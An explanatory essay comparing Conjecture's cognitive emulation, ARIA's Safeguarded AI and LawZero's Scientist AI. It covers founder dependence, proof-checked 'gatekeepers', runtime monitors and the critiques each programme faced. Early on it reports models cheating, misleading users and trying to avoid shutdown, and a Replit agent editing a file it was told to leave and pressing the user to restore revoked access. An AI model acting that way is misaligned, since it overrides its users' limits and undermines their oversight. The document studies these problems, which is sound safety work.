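# How three AI alignment programmes depend on their founders: cognitive emulation, Safeguarded AI and Scientist AI

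## The three programmes, their founders, and what it means to depend on one person

AI alignment research tries to make powerful artificial intelligence do what people want, or at least not harm them. Much of this work aims to make the leading laboratories' models safer. Some researchers think those models are the wrong thing to build, and have proposed alternatives. Three of these proposals grew into programmes with staff and money. Connor Leahy promoted cognitive emulation at the London company Conjecture. David Dalrymple, usually known as davidad, designed and ran Safeguarded AI at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research + Invention Agency. Scientist AI is Yoshua Bengio's project at the Montréal nonprofit LawZero.

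Each programme became known through one person. Founder dependence is the extent to which a programme's ideas, credibility, money, direction or survival would suffer if its founder left. Leahy and Dalrymple gave up their posts in 2026, while Bengio has kept his, so arguments about founder dependence can now be checked against some evidence.

### Why build a different kind of AI

Most software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Today's AI systems come from deep learning, in which engineers train artificial networks, loosely modelled on the brain, to find patterns in vast amounts of data. A large language model is such a network trained on text. To make it useful, engineers add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces thousands of responses and receives rewards for good ones and penalties for bad ones. Over millions of rounds, it gets better at producing whatever earns the reward.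 The same method can turn a model into an agent, a system that pursues goals by choosing actions that affect the world. Developers give the model a mathematical or programming problem with a checkable answer and reward the series of actions that solves it, as TIME explained when LawZero launched.

Nobody writes down what such a system will try to do, or how. Bengio compared the process to raising an animal, which one can feed and steer but not fully control. By June 2025 researchers had seen models cheat, mislead their users and try to avoid being shut down, almost always in contrived experiments. TIME reported one case from ordinary use, in which a coding agent made by Replit edited a file it had been explicitly told to leave alone. After engineers cut off its access, it tried to persuade the user to restore that access.

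The three founders shared this worry but drew different conclusions from it. Leahy (2024), in *2 Years*, separated alignment, which he defined as getting an AI to want what you want, from the easier problem of control, which is knowing what a system can and cannot do and having it carry out exactly what you tell it. He thought nobody had a solution to alignment, so he set out to solve control by building AI from bounded parts that reason in ways people can follow. Dalrymple argued, in an earlier version of ARIA's programme description, *Safeguarded AI*, that good test results are not enough when the stakes are high. He planned to check an AI system's outputs by mathematical proof, against a model of the world and a written safety specification, to reach the sort of guarantee people expect of nuclear power stations and airliners. Bengio objected to agency itself, and wants an AI that explains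 and predicts but has no goals of its own.

### Three small organisations

Conjecture is a private limited company, and its founders meant it to make a profit. Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced it on 8 April 2022. They wrote that they had chosen a commercial form because a company with products on the market would appeal to many investors, which would let them choose those who supported the mission (Conjecture, 2022). Early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The company took in roughly $10 million in 2022, most of it from investors.

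Sources give different dates for Conjecture's start because they refer to different events. Some give late 2021, when a team of four started work. The company was legally incorporated on 9 March 2022, according to Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a summary of company-register data. Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) also counts from that month, starting with three founders and five early employees. The public launch followed in April 2022.

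Conjecture stayed small. Leahy put the staff at 20 in February 2024, and Endole lists 21 employees for that year, four fewer than the year before. Over the same twelve months, the company's cash fell from about £7.7 million to £2.9 million. Conjecture may have received more than the $10 million of 2022, since Endole's figures imply that it owed about £21 million at the end of 2023 and less than £0.4 million a year later. Endole doesn't explain why the debt fell.

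Safeguarded AI, by contrast, is a research programme inside a public agency and has no legal form of its own. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives its budget as £59 million of British public money. Only a handful of people at ARIA run the programme. Outside teams, which ARIA calls Creators and pays under contract, do the research. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the drugs move. Comparing the programme's headcount with Conjecture's would therefore mean little, because most of the people who do the work have other employers and would still have them if the programme closed.

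LawZero is the youngest of the three. Bengio launched it on 3 June 2025 as a nonprofit, and LawZero (2025) said this structure should insulate the research from market and government pressures. It started with more than 15 researchers. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, had incubated the project and remained its operating partner. TIME reported that philanthropic donors had given nearly $30 million by the launch.

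These are small sums for the field. TIME compared LawZero's $30 million with the roughly $200 billion that the technology giants had spent on AI in the previous year, and remarked that even ten times LawZero's funding would look small. An organisation with this little money cannot win attention by training the most capable model, so it has to persuade other people that its plan is worth considering. That is probably one reason a single well-known advocate came to matter so much in all three cases.

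The three programmes differ in whether the plan or the institution came first. Dalrymple was working on what became Safeguarded AI before he joined ARIA, and Bengio traces LawZero to a change of scientific direction he made in 2023, two years before the launch. Conjecture, by contrast, existed before its plan for cognitive emulation. Its opening agenda in April 2022 covered the inner workings of language models, a theory of such models as simulators of text-producing processes, and the history and philosophy of alignment research, but not cognitive emulation. Leahy dated the first rough ideas for it to the late summer of 2022, and the company took more than another year to be, in his words, "all in". Conjecture had therefore already changed its plan once, and in principle could have survived another change. It is harder to say what would remain of Safeguarded AI or LawZero without the plan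 that each exists to carry out.

### The founders before their programmes

Leahy was a student at the Technical University of Munich in 2019 when he took GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to a hackathon on his laptop. In TIME's *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*, an interview from January 2024, he recalled seeing in it "a spark of generality" that made him give up the idea of a normal career. In July 2020 he, Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers on a chat server who wanted to reproduce GPT-2's much larger successor in the open. The group released a series of free models, including GPT-NeoX-20B, which was for a time the world's largest open-source language model. EleutherAI (2021) wrote after its first year that safety had been a main motive from the start, because outsiders cannot study the dangers of models that companies keep private. EleutherAI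 has since become a nonprofit institute with 15 staff, and Leahy no longer leads it, so one organisation he helped to found has already managed without him.

Dalrymple earned a graduate degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology at 16, the youngest person ever to do so according to Foresight Institute's *David Dalrymple*. He then worked as a software engineer at Twitter and elsewhere, and co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin. From 2021 to 2023 he was a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. According to his curriculum vitae, he began there with metaethics, hoping to align AI with moral truth "in case that exists". He then moved to an approach closer to safety engineering, the Open Agency Architecture, which became Safeguarded AI.

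Bengio has had by far the longest career of the three. He helped pioneer deep learning, the technique behind the systems he now warns about, and in the early 1990s he co-founded the laboratory that became Mila. He has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and no computer scientist has more citations. In 2023 he turned to the risks of AI and signed a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He stepped down as Mila's scientific director in March 2025, three months before he launched LawZero.

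Dalrymple counts as a founder here because, when assessing dependence, a founder is whoever set out a programme's plan and first led it, whether or not that person legally founded the organisation. He did not create ARIA, own any part of it or raise its money. He was a Programme Director, who designs, funds and steers one research programme for a fixed term, and ARIA could appoint somebody else to the job, as it did in 2026. By this definition, his claim to be a founder is if anything stronger than Leahy's. ARIA credits him with five years spent formulating the vision behind the programme, whereas Conjecture had three legal founders and found its plan after hiring its first staff.

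### Five ways to depend on a founder

Losing a founder can leave a research programme short of ideas but financially sound, or the reverse. The business term "key-person risk", meaning the risk that losing one individual badly damages an organisation, doesn't distinguish between these cases. It is more useful to consider each kind of dependence separately and ask what would change if the founder left tomorrow but the staff, money and papers stayed. In practice, founders tend to take a few colleagues with them, and sometimes a donor, but assuming that these stay separates the founder's own contribution from that of the people and money that might leave too.

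A programme may depend on its founder as the source of its ideas. If the founder left, we assume the programme would keep the published ideas but lose whatever the founder never wrote down, such as the reasons for preferring one route to another, or the approaches that failed before anyone else joined. The way to judge how much would be lost is to imagine an experiment whose result contradicts the plan. The programme has absorbed the founder's ideas if the remaining staff could work out what to try next, rather than only continue with the existing list of tasks. Secrecy makes this hard to judge from outside. Conjecture announced at its launch that it would withhold research by default, for fear of spreading dangerous knowledge, so an outsider could not tell whether an unpublished idea was written down within the company or existed only in somebody's head.

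Reputation works differently because the damage from losing it comes later. A researcher's scientific standing is the trust and attention they receive because of past work, prizes and citations, and a young organisation can benefit from its founder's. LawZero twice described Bengio as the most cited AI researcher in the world in its short launch announcement. The test assumes that a programme keeps the money it already has, so the question is whether a new donor, or a gifted graduate with other offers, would consider the programme as seriously without the founder's name.

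Reputation is different from public voice, though the same person often supplies both. A person may have either without the other, as when a campaigner with a modest research record reaches millions. A programme depends on its founder's public voice if, after the founder left, reporters and officials would stop calling or nobody remaining could answer them to the same effect. The harm from losing that voice also depends on what the founder used it for. When Leahy spoke to TIME on his way to the World Economic Forum in Davos, he argued for legal liability for deepfakes and an international cap on the computing power used in AI experiments. Cognitive emulation does not come up in the published interview. Losing that kind of voice might badly hurt a political campaign but have little effect on a technical plan.

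A programme may also depend on its founder to change course. Any research plan will need revision, and in some organisations only the founder can order it. If that founder leaves and nobody else has the authority, the staff may continue with the old plan long after the evidence shows that it is failing. A successor who inherits all of the founder's power might instead drop the plan within a month. The test is therefore who could redirect the programme on the day after the founder leaves, and who could stop them. The founder's exit changes less where a board or parent agency already holds that power.

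Of the five, continuity is the most likely to decide whether a programme still exists in a year. It covers signing contracts, supervising junior staff, and succession, meaning the transfer of the founder's role to someone else, planned or not. A programme passes the test if, were its founder to leave, this month's work would still be under way next month and someone could fill the post before staff started looking for other jobs. A programme can pass this test and fail in every other respect, as when an institute pays salaries on time for years after it has run out of ideas.

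The answers can differ widely for a single group, as an invented example shows. Imagine twelve engineers who check the software in hospital infusion pumps. Their founder, Ruth, published the full method eight years ago, and two younger colleagues have since taken it further than she did, so the group hardly depends on her for ideas. But it depends heavily on her reputation, because two foundations pay for nearly everything and their directors do so because they have trusted her judgement for twenty years. Few people outside hospital purchasing departments have heard of the group, so it doesn't depend on her to speak for it in public. Under the group's statutes, only Ruth can open or close a line of work, and there is no provision for her absence. Her deputy runs the laboratory from day to day and signs the contracts.

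If Ruth left tomorrow, the trouble would start in the second year, when the grants came up for renewal, or when a manufacturer redesigned its pumps and the engineers had to abandon a project but none of them had the authority to do so. A visitor six months after she left would notice nothing, and might conclude that the group had never needed her. If she had left nine years earlier, before she published the method, the deputy would have had nothing to run.

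## How cognitive emulation was meant to work, and whose idea it was

On 25 February 2023, Conjecture set out a plan in *Cognitive Emulation* to build "boundable" systems. It left for later the larger problem of aligning an artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The company didn't formally define "boundable", but judging by how it used the word, a system is boundable if its developers can correctly state, before running it, what it will be unable to do.

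Nobody can do this for a large language model. People were still finding new abilities in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, long after its release. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's average error falls as the model grows, but Conjecture pointed out that they can't predict from this which abilities will appear. A developer who keeps enlarging a model therefore can't tell when it will become dangerous. Conjecture used the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing how. It expected to need some Magic, but wanted to use as little as possible and to know exactly where it was.

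### Why human-like reasoning was supposed to help

Conjecture wanted systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A cognitive emulation would reproduce the steps of a person's reasoning, but not the workings of the brain. Conjecture would accept either ordinary code or a neural network for any step, as long as no unexplained computation was involved. Some researchers hope instead to scan a person's brain and simulate it, on the theory that a faithful copy of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy too, but such a copy would be as hard to understand as the original.

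There are two arguments for expecting such a system to have predictable limits. The first is that if a system reaches its answers through steps a person could follow, an engineer can go through them, see which abilities they require, and expect the system to use no others. The second is from experience. Employers know roughly how much damage a dishonest clerk can do in an afternoon, and laws and office procedures rest on the tacit assumption that nobody can do a million times more. An AI confined to human-level ability would fail in familiar ways, so existing precautions should work on it. Conjecture offered a test of whether someone had really built such a system. In any scheme that relies on people, replacing them with cognitive emulations should change little.

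The case for cognitive emulation depends mostly on the first argument. A pocket calculator's abilities can be fully bounded even though it doesn't reason like a person, while people have exceeded what anyone would have predicted of them. A reader of *Cognitive Emulation* on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish, gave the example of arithmetic, which humans were poor at until they invented positional numerals and then became surprisingly good at. Resembling a human mind therefore doesn't by itself limit what a system can do. The resemblance helps engineers understand the parts they examine, but the limit comes from being able to see all the parts.

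Conjecture claimed only that we know from long experience when people behave tolerably, not that people are especially safe. It also conceded that a malicious or careless user could still do great harm with a bounded system. It hoped that bounded systems would speed up research on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, before anyone built it.

### Building a system from parts

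None of Conjecture's texts on the plan explains a complete system step by step, so the example here is invented. Suppose a wholesaler wants software to decide whether to pay its suppliers' invoices. The usual method is to give the invoice, the order and the e-mails to the most capable model available and ask it whether to pay.

A team following Conjecture would first ask the clerk who does the job now to write down how she does it. Her list might have perhaps 20 steps, such as finding the order number, looking up the order, comparing the quantities and checking whether anybody reported damage. Most of these need no AI, since ordinary code can look up an order or multiply a price by a quantity. The team would use a language model only where code fails, such as deciding whether a driver's note reading "two pallets, one wet" counts as a damage report, and would train the model for that question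 alone. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), which followed in July, recommended using language models "sparingly" and called the finished pieces "AI macros".

Each step leaves a readable record of what it received and what it concluded, and the record marks every place where a model made the judgement. Conjecture compared this with the programming language Rust, which rules out certain memory errors except in code that the programmer has labelled "unsafe", so programmers know where to look for them. A record also helps to establish who is responsible. Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, imagined a line in Facebook's recommendation code that demoted members of an ethnic minority. A court could find that line and the person who wrote it, but there would be no such line if a neural network had learned to do the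 same thing.

Finally, the team joins the steps and keeps them for reuse, so the returns department might later use the damage-report macro. Conjecture envisaged libraries of these macros, with a person taking part each time the system built a new one, and it ruled out autonomous agents.

Small error rates add up over a long chain of steps. In the same illustration, suppose that each of the 20 steps comes out right 99% of the time and that errors are independent. The probability that all 20 come out right is then 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the software mishandles nearly one invoice in five. For it to mishandle only one in a hundred, each step could fail no more than about once in 2,000 attempts.

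Because each step leaves a record, a checker can inspect it before the next one begins. Suppose the checker catches 90% of errors and the software repeats each faulty step until it passes. Undetected errors fall from one step in 100 to about one in 1,000, and the whole workflow succeeds about 98% of the time. This requires 20 checks per invoice. If the clerk did them at half a minute each, they would take her ten minutes, and she might as well do the job herself. A second language model would be faster, but it could double the computing bill and might miss the same errors as the first, in which case it would catch far fewer than 90% of them. A checker that wrongly rejects 2% of good work would also raise about 40 false alarms in every 100 invoices while catching about 18 real errors.

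In February 2024 Leahy wrote that Conjecture's method would produce building blocks that work "with perfect accuracy", and that a system able to do a task once could repeat it any number of times without fault. That holds only if no step ever fails. A step that fails once in 10,000 attempts on average will more likely than not fail at least once in 10,000 repetitions. Leahy was also describing reliability, whereas the original proposal concerned what a system cannot do. Reliability is easier to sell, but a system can be highly reliable and still have dangerous abilities, or be strictly bounded and do its job badly.

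### The 2024 roadmap

By December 2024 Leahy and Alfour were presenting the plan as a branch of software engineering. They argued that people want "cognitive software" from AI, meaning programs for jobs that one could describe on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern. In their view AI developers lacked the habits that make other software dependable. Programmers can't test part of a neural network in isolation, as they can a function in an ordinary program, and a change that repairs one fault often causes another somewhere else. Cognitive emulation was the last of the roadmap's five stages.

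The first stage was infrastructure. Conjecture's researchers had found that databases, log-ins and servers held them up more than any shortage of ideas, so the company built Tactics, an online platform where a user can write and publish a small AI program in as little as one line. The second stage was CTAC, a programming language modelled on Ltac. Ltac is used to steer Coq, software that helps mathematicians write computer-checked proofs. In Ltac, the single word "try" attempts a move and undoes it if it fails. Leahy and Alfour wanted equally short commands for programs that use language models, such as a command that checks the latest steps and stops for a person if something seems to have gone wrong. They called CTAC an early proof of concept.

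In the third stage, "horizontal scaling", developers would add many more tasks of similar difficulty while keeping track of the whole system. Leahy and Alfour took inspiration from Voyager, a system in which OpenAI's GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing short programs that control the game. It saves these programs and calls old ones from new ones, so whatever it learns ends up as code a person can read. Voyager is the most concrete example of a boundable system in Conjecture's writing, and it also shows how such a system can go wrong. Some of its programs had sensible jobs, such as crafting a chest. But it also wrote a separate program for catching five fish safely, and a second version of one for mining five pieces of coal. Thousands of programs like these would be unreadable as a whole, even if each one was clear. To prevent this, Leahy and Alfour proposed that people inspect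 programs before, during and after each run, and apply the measures of complexity that software engineers already use.

The fourth stage, "vertical scaling", was for harder tasks that require changes to the model itself. Developers usually train the model on more data and hope this produces the change they want. Leahy and Alfour wanted to teach it one piece of knowledge at a time, examine what it had concluded from each, and undo the lesson if necessary. But any model they started from would already contain a great deal that nobody could list, and working backwards to find out what was in it looked hopeless to them. So they imagined an "Empty Language Model", which would learn patterns but no facts until developers added the facts one by one. Conjecture couldn't afford to build one. Instead it studied how existing models generalise from small amounts of extra training, work that Leahy and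 Alfour described as highly speculative.

The company would write programs that imitate human thinking only in the fifth stage. The example was the proof-finding tricks that mathematicians mostly pass on by word of mouth. Leahy and Alfour reported a fair amount of work on the last two stages, but postponed their account of what human cognition is and how to achieve it. The roadmap was thus most detailed on the parts that had least to do with cognitive emulation, such as databases and a decent programming language, which anyone who builds products with language models needs.

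### Technical objections

LessWrong readers quickly saw a difficulty in the chess slogan. One, who rated himself an average club player, said that his good moves come from an intuition he can't explain, and that AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught chess network, seemed to play the same way. If human skill is largely opaque, a faithful imitation will be opaque too. Conjecture had conceded in a footnote that much human intuition counts as Magic, and it proposed confining the Magic to small, labelled places.

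Confinement works well for some parts and badly for others. The model that reads drivers' notes for the wholesaler can answer only yes or no, so it can do little harm whatever else it knows. A model that writes programs, as Voyager's does, can produce a much wider range of outputs, and training it for one job does not remove what it learned before. The Empty Language Model was meant to solve this problem. Without it, Conjecture could not say what a part was able to do, even though it could limit what the part was allowed to do.

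Another objection concerned numbers and speed. As a reader of *Cognitive Emulation* remarked, a single emulation working at human pace achieves only what an employer could get by hiring someone. But a thousand of them running a thousand times faster would no longer resemble a human being. Conjecture's July introduction partly answered this by excluding swarms of agents and requiring a person in the loop. The work can then go only as fast as that person, which is awkward for a plan meant to accelerate alignment research enormously.

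Several readers doubted that the approach could compete. One thought it resembled the approaches to AI that came before deep learning and worked far less well. Conjecture had partly conceded this, calling its route slower and comparing it to Deep Blue, a chess computer that took a great deal of specialised human labour and was still much weaker than AlphaZero. A reader who mistakenly thought the plan involved modelling the brain estimated that it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and expected dangerous AI to arrive first.

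Leahy replied in 2024 that businesses would prefer a dull system that does ten simple tasks in order, every time, to a brilliant one that can't be trusted. That may be true for routine work such as invoicing, but it gives no reason to expect that laboratories pursuing the most capable AI would stop. Leahy and Alfour's roadmap answered this more directly by assuming that humanity chooses not to go straight for superintelligence. It referred readers to a separate plan, *A Narrow Path*, for the policies that would bring this about. The technical programme therefore depended on a political success that Conjecture could not achieve through engineering, and Leahy's campaigning mattered more to it than his silence about cognitive emulation in some interviews would suggest.

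The most common complaint was that there was too little to assess. One reader wrote that the proposal sounded "like a wish to me, not like a research agenda", and others asked for a single concrete line of research. Conjecture was habitually secretive, and it withheld most of the plan's technical details because other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. A reader asked why anyone would keep methods of control secret. The reason is probably that a method for making language models more dependable also makes them more useful, including to competitors. The roadmap, published 21 months later, partly answered the complaint by describing actual tools.

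### What Conjecture built

Leahy wrote in February 2024 that Conjecture was working with its first business customers. By the end of that year, anyone could try Tactics and CTAC online, and the company had published tutorials for making a text-based game and a copy of Infinite Craft, a web game. Internally, its staff had tried to build a writing assistant and a search engine, and had developed tools for tracing how a prompt affects a neural network.

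All this shows that people could write small AI programs with Conjecture's software, but it provides little evidence about whether the programs had predictable limits. Conjecture's four main texts on the plan include no error rate, no comparison with an ordinary language model, and no limit that the company had predicted and then tried to break. Conjecture could fairly easily have arranged a public test by listing tasks that a given system should be unable to perform, inviting outsiders to make it perform them, and publishing the result. It could have done this without revealing how the system worked.

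### Leahy's idea or Conjecture's?

The two 2023 texts appeared under Conjecture's name. *What is Conjecture's research agenda?*, an explainer, quotes the proposal's description of a finished system and attributes it to Leahy and Alfour jointly. Both men signed the 2024 roadmap, which occasionally switches from "we" to an "I" that could be either of them. Leahy alone signed the anniversary essay of February 2024. These texts don't show which parts of the idea came from which man.

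Alfour did more than add his name to the plan. In December 2022, while it was taking shape, he, not Leahy, put Conjecture's views in a long written discussion with Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. This shows that a second founder could defend the company's technical views to an expert, though it doesn't prove that he devised any particular part of cognitive emulation. Leahy explained the plan to a wider public, for instance in Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), and this is probably why outsiders tend to think of it as his.

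Conjecture did not claim to have invented many of the ideas behind cognitive emulation. It named several people with similar ideas, including Christiano and Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, and saw its contribution as taking those ideas seriously and fitting them together. A successor could go back to the same people's work, but they had not decided which parts to combine or what order to build them in. Leahy, Alfour and their staff's knowledge of those decisions would be the hardest to replace.

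People outside Conjecture discussed the plan a good deal, but apparently nobody else tried to build it. About 60 later posts and comments on LessWrong and a related forum linked to Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*. They include surveys of the field from 2023 and 2024, several lists of questions for Conjecture, and a post from March 2025 called "Bounded AI might be viable", but judging by their titles, none presents a system built to the plan. One reader had predicted this in 2023, arguing that a small organisation has influence when others can add its work to their own, as they could with Conjecture's earlier research on how language models work internally. Cognitive emulation gave them nothing they could add in this way. Anyone working from the published texts would have the principles and a description of the tools, but would still have to work out which steps make up human reasoning.

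## How Safeguarded AI was meant to work, and how much of it was one person's design

Dalrymple set out his plan for Safeguarded AI in February 2024 in the programme's original thesis, the document in which an ARIA Programme Director explains what they want to fund and why. He was prepared to use an AI system that nobody understood, even one far more capable than any person, as long as a mathematical proof accompanied whatever it produced. Cognitive emulation, by contrast, depended on people being able to follow the system's reasoning.

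Developers usually judge a model's safety by testing it. They count its bad answers to a list of questions, or ask skilled people to provoke bad answers. Both methods try only some of the possible inputs and reveal little about the rest. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) reports that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee for every starting condition that a system might plausibly meet. A proof can cover all of these conditions, whereas a list of tests cannot, because there are infinitely many.

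### The gatekeeper

Proving anything about the real world requires a mathematical description of it, which Dalrymple called the world model. The model lists the states that some part of the world can be in and describes how one state leads to another, including when an AI system acts. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable and how probable the others are allowed to be. A verifier establishes that the AI system meets the specification within the world model.

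Dalrymple split the verifier's job in two. A powerful AI would search for the proof and write it out as a proof certificate, a record detailed enough for a much simpler program to check. That program, the proof checker, would be small enough for people to confirm by hand that it worked. A false proof would fail the check no matter what wrote it, so nobody would have to trust the AI.

The work would start with the world model. AI assistants would read scientific papers and measurements, question experts, and propose additions to the model. People would review every change, much as programmers review each other's code. Dalrymple wanted these assistants to have only roughly human ability, presumably because an error or deception at this stage would undermine everything built on it. Meanwhile, the people the system might affect would agree on acceptable risks, and other assistants would help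 them express those risks as a specification.

A stronger AI, possibly a superhuman one, would then train a neural network to do the job and look for a proof that this network met the specification. If the attempt failed, the checker would return an error message or a case where the network violated the specification, and training would continue with that case included. Once a proof passed, people would decide whether to deploy the network. ARIA called this arrangement a "gatekeeper".

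### An example: keeping a grid's frequency steady

Electricity grids were among the uses ARIA had in mind. The figures in the following example are invented. A grid's frequency falls when people draw more power than the generators supply. Suppose the frequency should be 50 hertz, and a shortfall of one gigawatt lowers it by 0.2 hertz every second. The operator has batteries that can supply one gigawatt after a delay of half a second, and wants a neural network to control them.

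The world model contains these facts, along with how often power stations fail and how much demand can change. The specification requires the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz throughout each day with a probability of at least 99.99%. If a one-gigawatt power station fails, the frequency drops only to 49.9 hertz before the batteries make up the difference, but a second failure before the operator has restored the reserves would push it below 49.5. The proof has to show that such double failures, and everything else that could go wrong in the model, have a combined probability of at most one in 10,000 a day.

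One kind of certificate on Dalrymple's list works like a danger score. It gives every possible state of the grid a number that is never negative, and three conditions must hold:

- The score is at most 0.0001 in every state from which the network may start the day.
- It is at least 1 in every state outside the frequency band.
- While the network is in control, the score never rises on average from one moment to the next.

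A score that starts at 0.0001 and never rises on average has at most a one in 10,000 chance of ever reaching 1, so the frequency has at most that chance of leaving the band. Finding a suitable score is hard, and an AI might have to train a second neural network to calculate it. Checking the score is easier. The checker divides the possible states into a finite number of regions and confirms that the conditions hold in each.

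Now suppose the model omits a factory setting that turns off rooftop solar panels supplying 1.5 gigawatts when the frequency falls to 49.9 hertz. A power station fails. Half a second later the batteries replace its output, but the panels turn off and create a new shortfall of 1.5 gigawatts. The frequency falls by 0.3 hertz a second and leaves the band in under a second and a half. The proof contains no mistake, but it applies to a grid without those panels. Dalrymple knew that models go out of date in this way, and one of the possible projects in his thesis was to keep network models current as households install solar panels.

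Dalrymple and colleagues gave a simple formula for the effect of such errors. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps will be safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the grid model has one chance in 1,000 of being wrong on any given day. With a perfect model, the proof would guarantee a whole year inside the band with a probability of about 96%. Allowing for errors in the model reduces this to 67%, and even a proof that the system never fails within the model would raise it only to 69%. The 1-in-1,000 figure is also less certain than the proof's daily failure limit of one in 10,000, because someone has to estimate it from experience.

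### Three technical areas and a hoped-for agreement

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each of which was to answer a particular doubt.

Technical Area 1, Scaffolding, was a response to people who thought that nobody could define real-world safety formally. It was to deliver the proof checker and a tool that experts who are not mathematicians could use to write models and specifications. Models from different fields had to fit together so that, for example, a lockdown in an epidemic model would change the demand for electricity in a grid model. Dalrymple therefore wanted a common language that could express the many kinds of model scientists already use. The language also had to represent both risks with a known probability and possibilities to which nobody can assign one.

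Technical Area 2, Machine Learning, was meant to address doubts that provably safe systems could compete on cost and performance. One British institution would further train existing AI models to write world models, find proofs and produce networks that are easy to verify. It would then show in simulation that a network with a safety proof could outperform networks without one. Dalrymple wanted the institution to keep most of its methods secret because they would also make AI easier to misuse. ARIA set aside £18 million for the extra training, but dropped this part of the plan in November 2025.

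Technical Area 3, Applications, was meant to answer the objection that nobody would use such systems. Two to four teams would each work in one field, and the goal was for at least one organisation to use a verified system in its daily operations. ARIA looked for fields that scientists already understood, where the difficulty came from the number of interacting parts. Power grids and supply chains fit these criteria, but much of what people fear from advanced AI, such as new diseases and mass persuasion, does not.

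A safe grid controller would not stop another company from building a dangerous AI. Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade rival developers to use their most powerful systems only behind gatekeepers, and he modelled their choice as a game between two players. A score of 1 means winning the race with an ordinary AI that turns out well, and 0 means catastrophe. If both players choose the safe design, each can expect 0.66. A player who then switched to ordinary AI would get 0.51, so an agreement to use the safe design would hold once both had joined. But if both choose ordinary AI, each gets 0.28, and a player who adopted the safe design alone would get only 0.08, so neither would gain by going first.

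The result depends heavily on the assumption that ordinary AI ends in catastrophe half the time. Dalrymple chose 50% because it was the least confident value, not because of any evidence. With his other figures unchanged, a player gains by abandoning the agreement if the risk is below about 34%. The plan therefore needed developers to share much of his pessimism.

### Objections to relying on proof

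Nora Ammann, then the programme's Technical Specialist and later Dalrymple's successor, answered the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She considered Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) one of the two most substantive critiques. Dickson's main example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but they had proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed only about a fifth of the risk to software.

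Ammann agreed that the guarantees are about a model, but said that a model can be vague without being false. A model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature may be correct even though it doesn't predict the temperature. Similarly, the grid model can let demand take any value within a range. But wider ranges make proofs harder to find. If the grid model allowed for a sudden loss of five gigawatts, no network with one gigawatt of batteries could pass.

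The method therefore works only where a range can be wide enough to be true and still narrow enough to be useful. Grids probably qualify, because the habits of millions of customers average out. Ammann considered grids a good fit and chatbots a poor one. Because she expected the method to handle AI systems that might manipulate people, a reader of her post asked how anyone could build such a model of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested letting each modelled person behave in any of a set of ways, and proving safety for all of them. For an AI that talks to people, that set would have to include nearly everything a clever speaker could get someone to do, so very little would be provable.

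Biology caused the sharpest disagreement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposed, among other uses, an AI that would screen DNA orders and reject any sequence that could help produce a pathogen or poison. Dickson replied that predicting a new virus's effects would mean simulating a whole human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compared the request to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

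Ammann thought that a cruder check, far easier than simulating a body, would do. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, one could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This would also block some useful gene therapies. Ammann admitted that the wider defence system she wanted to build on this check was beyond current abilities. The check also covers less than the original proposal, since it would pass a virus that destroys wheat but cannot infect people.

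Specifications cause trouble even when the model is good. Dalrymple's thesis included this sample requirement, put here in words:

P(the AI's actions harm someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing) < 1/10,000

When Dickson claimed that advocates expected failure rates of zero, Agustín Martinez Suñé, who now works on the programme at ARIA, pointed to probabilities like this one. The harder problem is defining "harm" using quantities in the model. The grid example uses frequency as a substitute for harm. A network could keep the frequency steady by cutting off a hospital, so the specification needs another rule to forbid that, and probably many more. The requirement also compares the network's actions with doing nothing, so a network that lets a blackout happen still meets it if the blackout would have happened anyway.

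Ammann argued in defence that engineers need only specify the conditions a system must avoid in one setting, without defining everything people value. Kolly and Segerie recorded Dalrymple's illustration of this in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023). You can protect your hearing without understanding music, by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. That works because loudness is a good measure of the danger. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable AI is optimising for it.

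Ammann proposed a monitor to guard against whatever a model leaves out. It would compare incoming data with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup system if they diverged. The guarantee always depended on the model being right, and the monitor checks whether it is, which answers one reader's objection that a real guarantee would make the monitor pointless. The case of the solar panels shows a more serious limitation, because the backup system would have less than a second and a half to act and the batteries would already be at full output. It could save the grid only if somebody had paid for spare capacity against a fault that nobody had foreseen.

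### What better AI provers change

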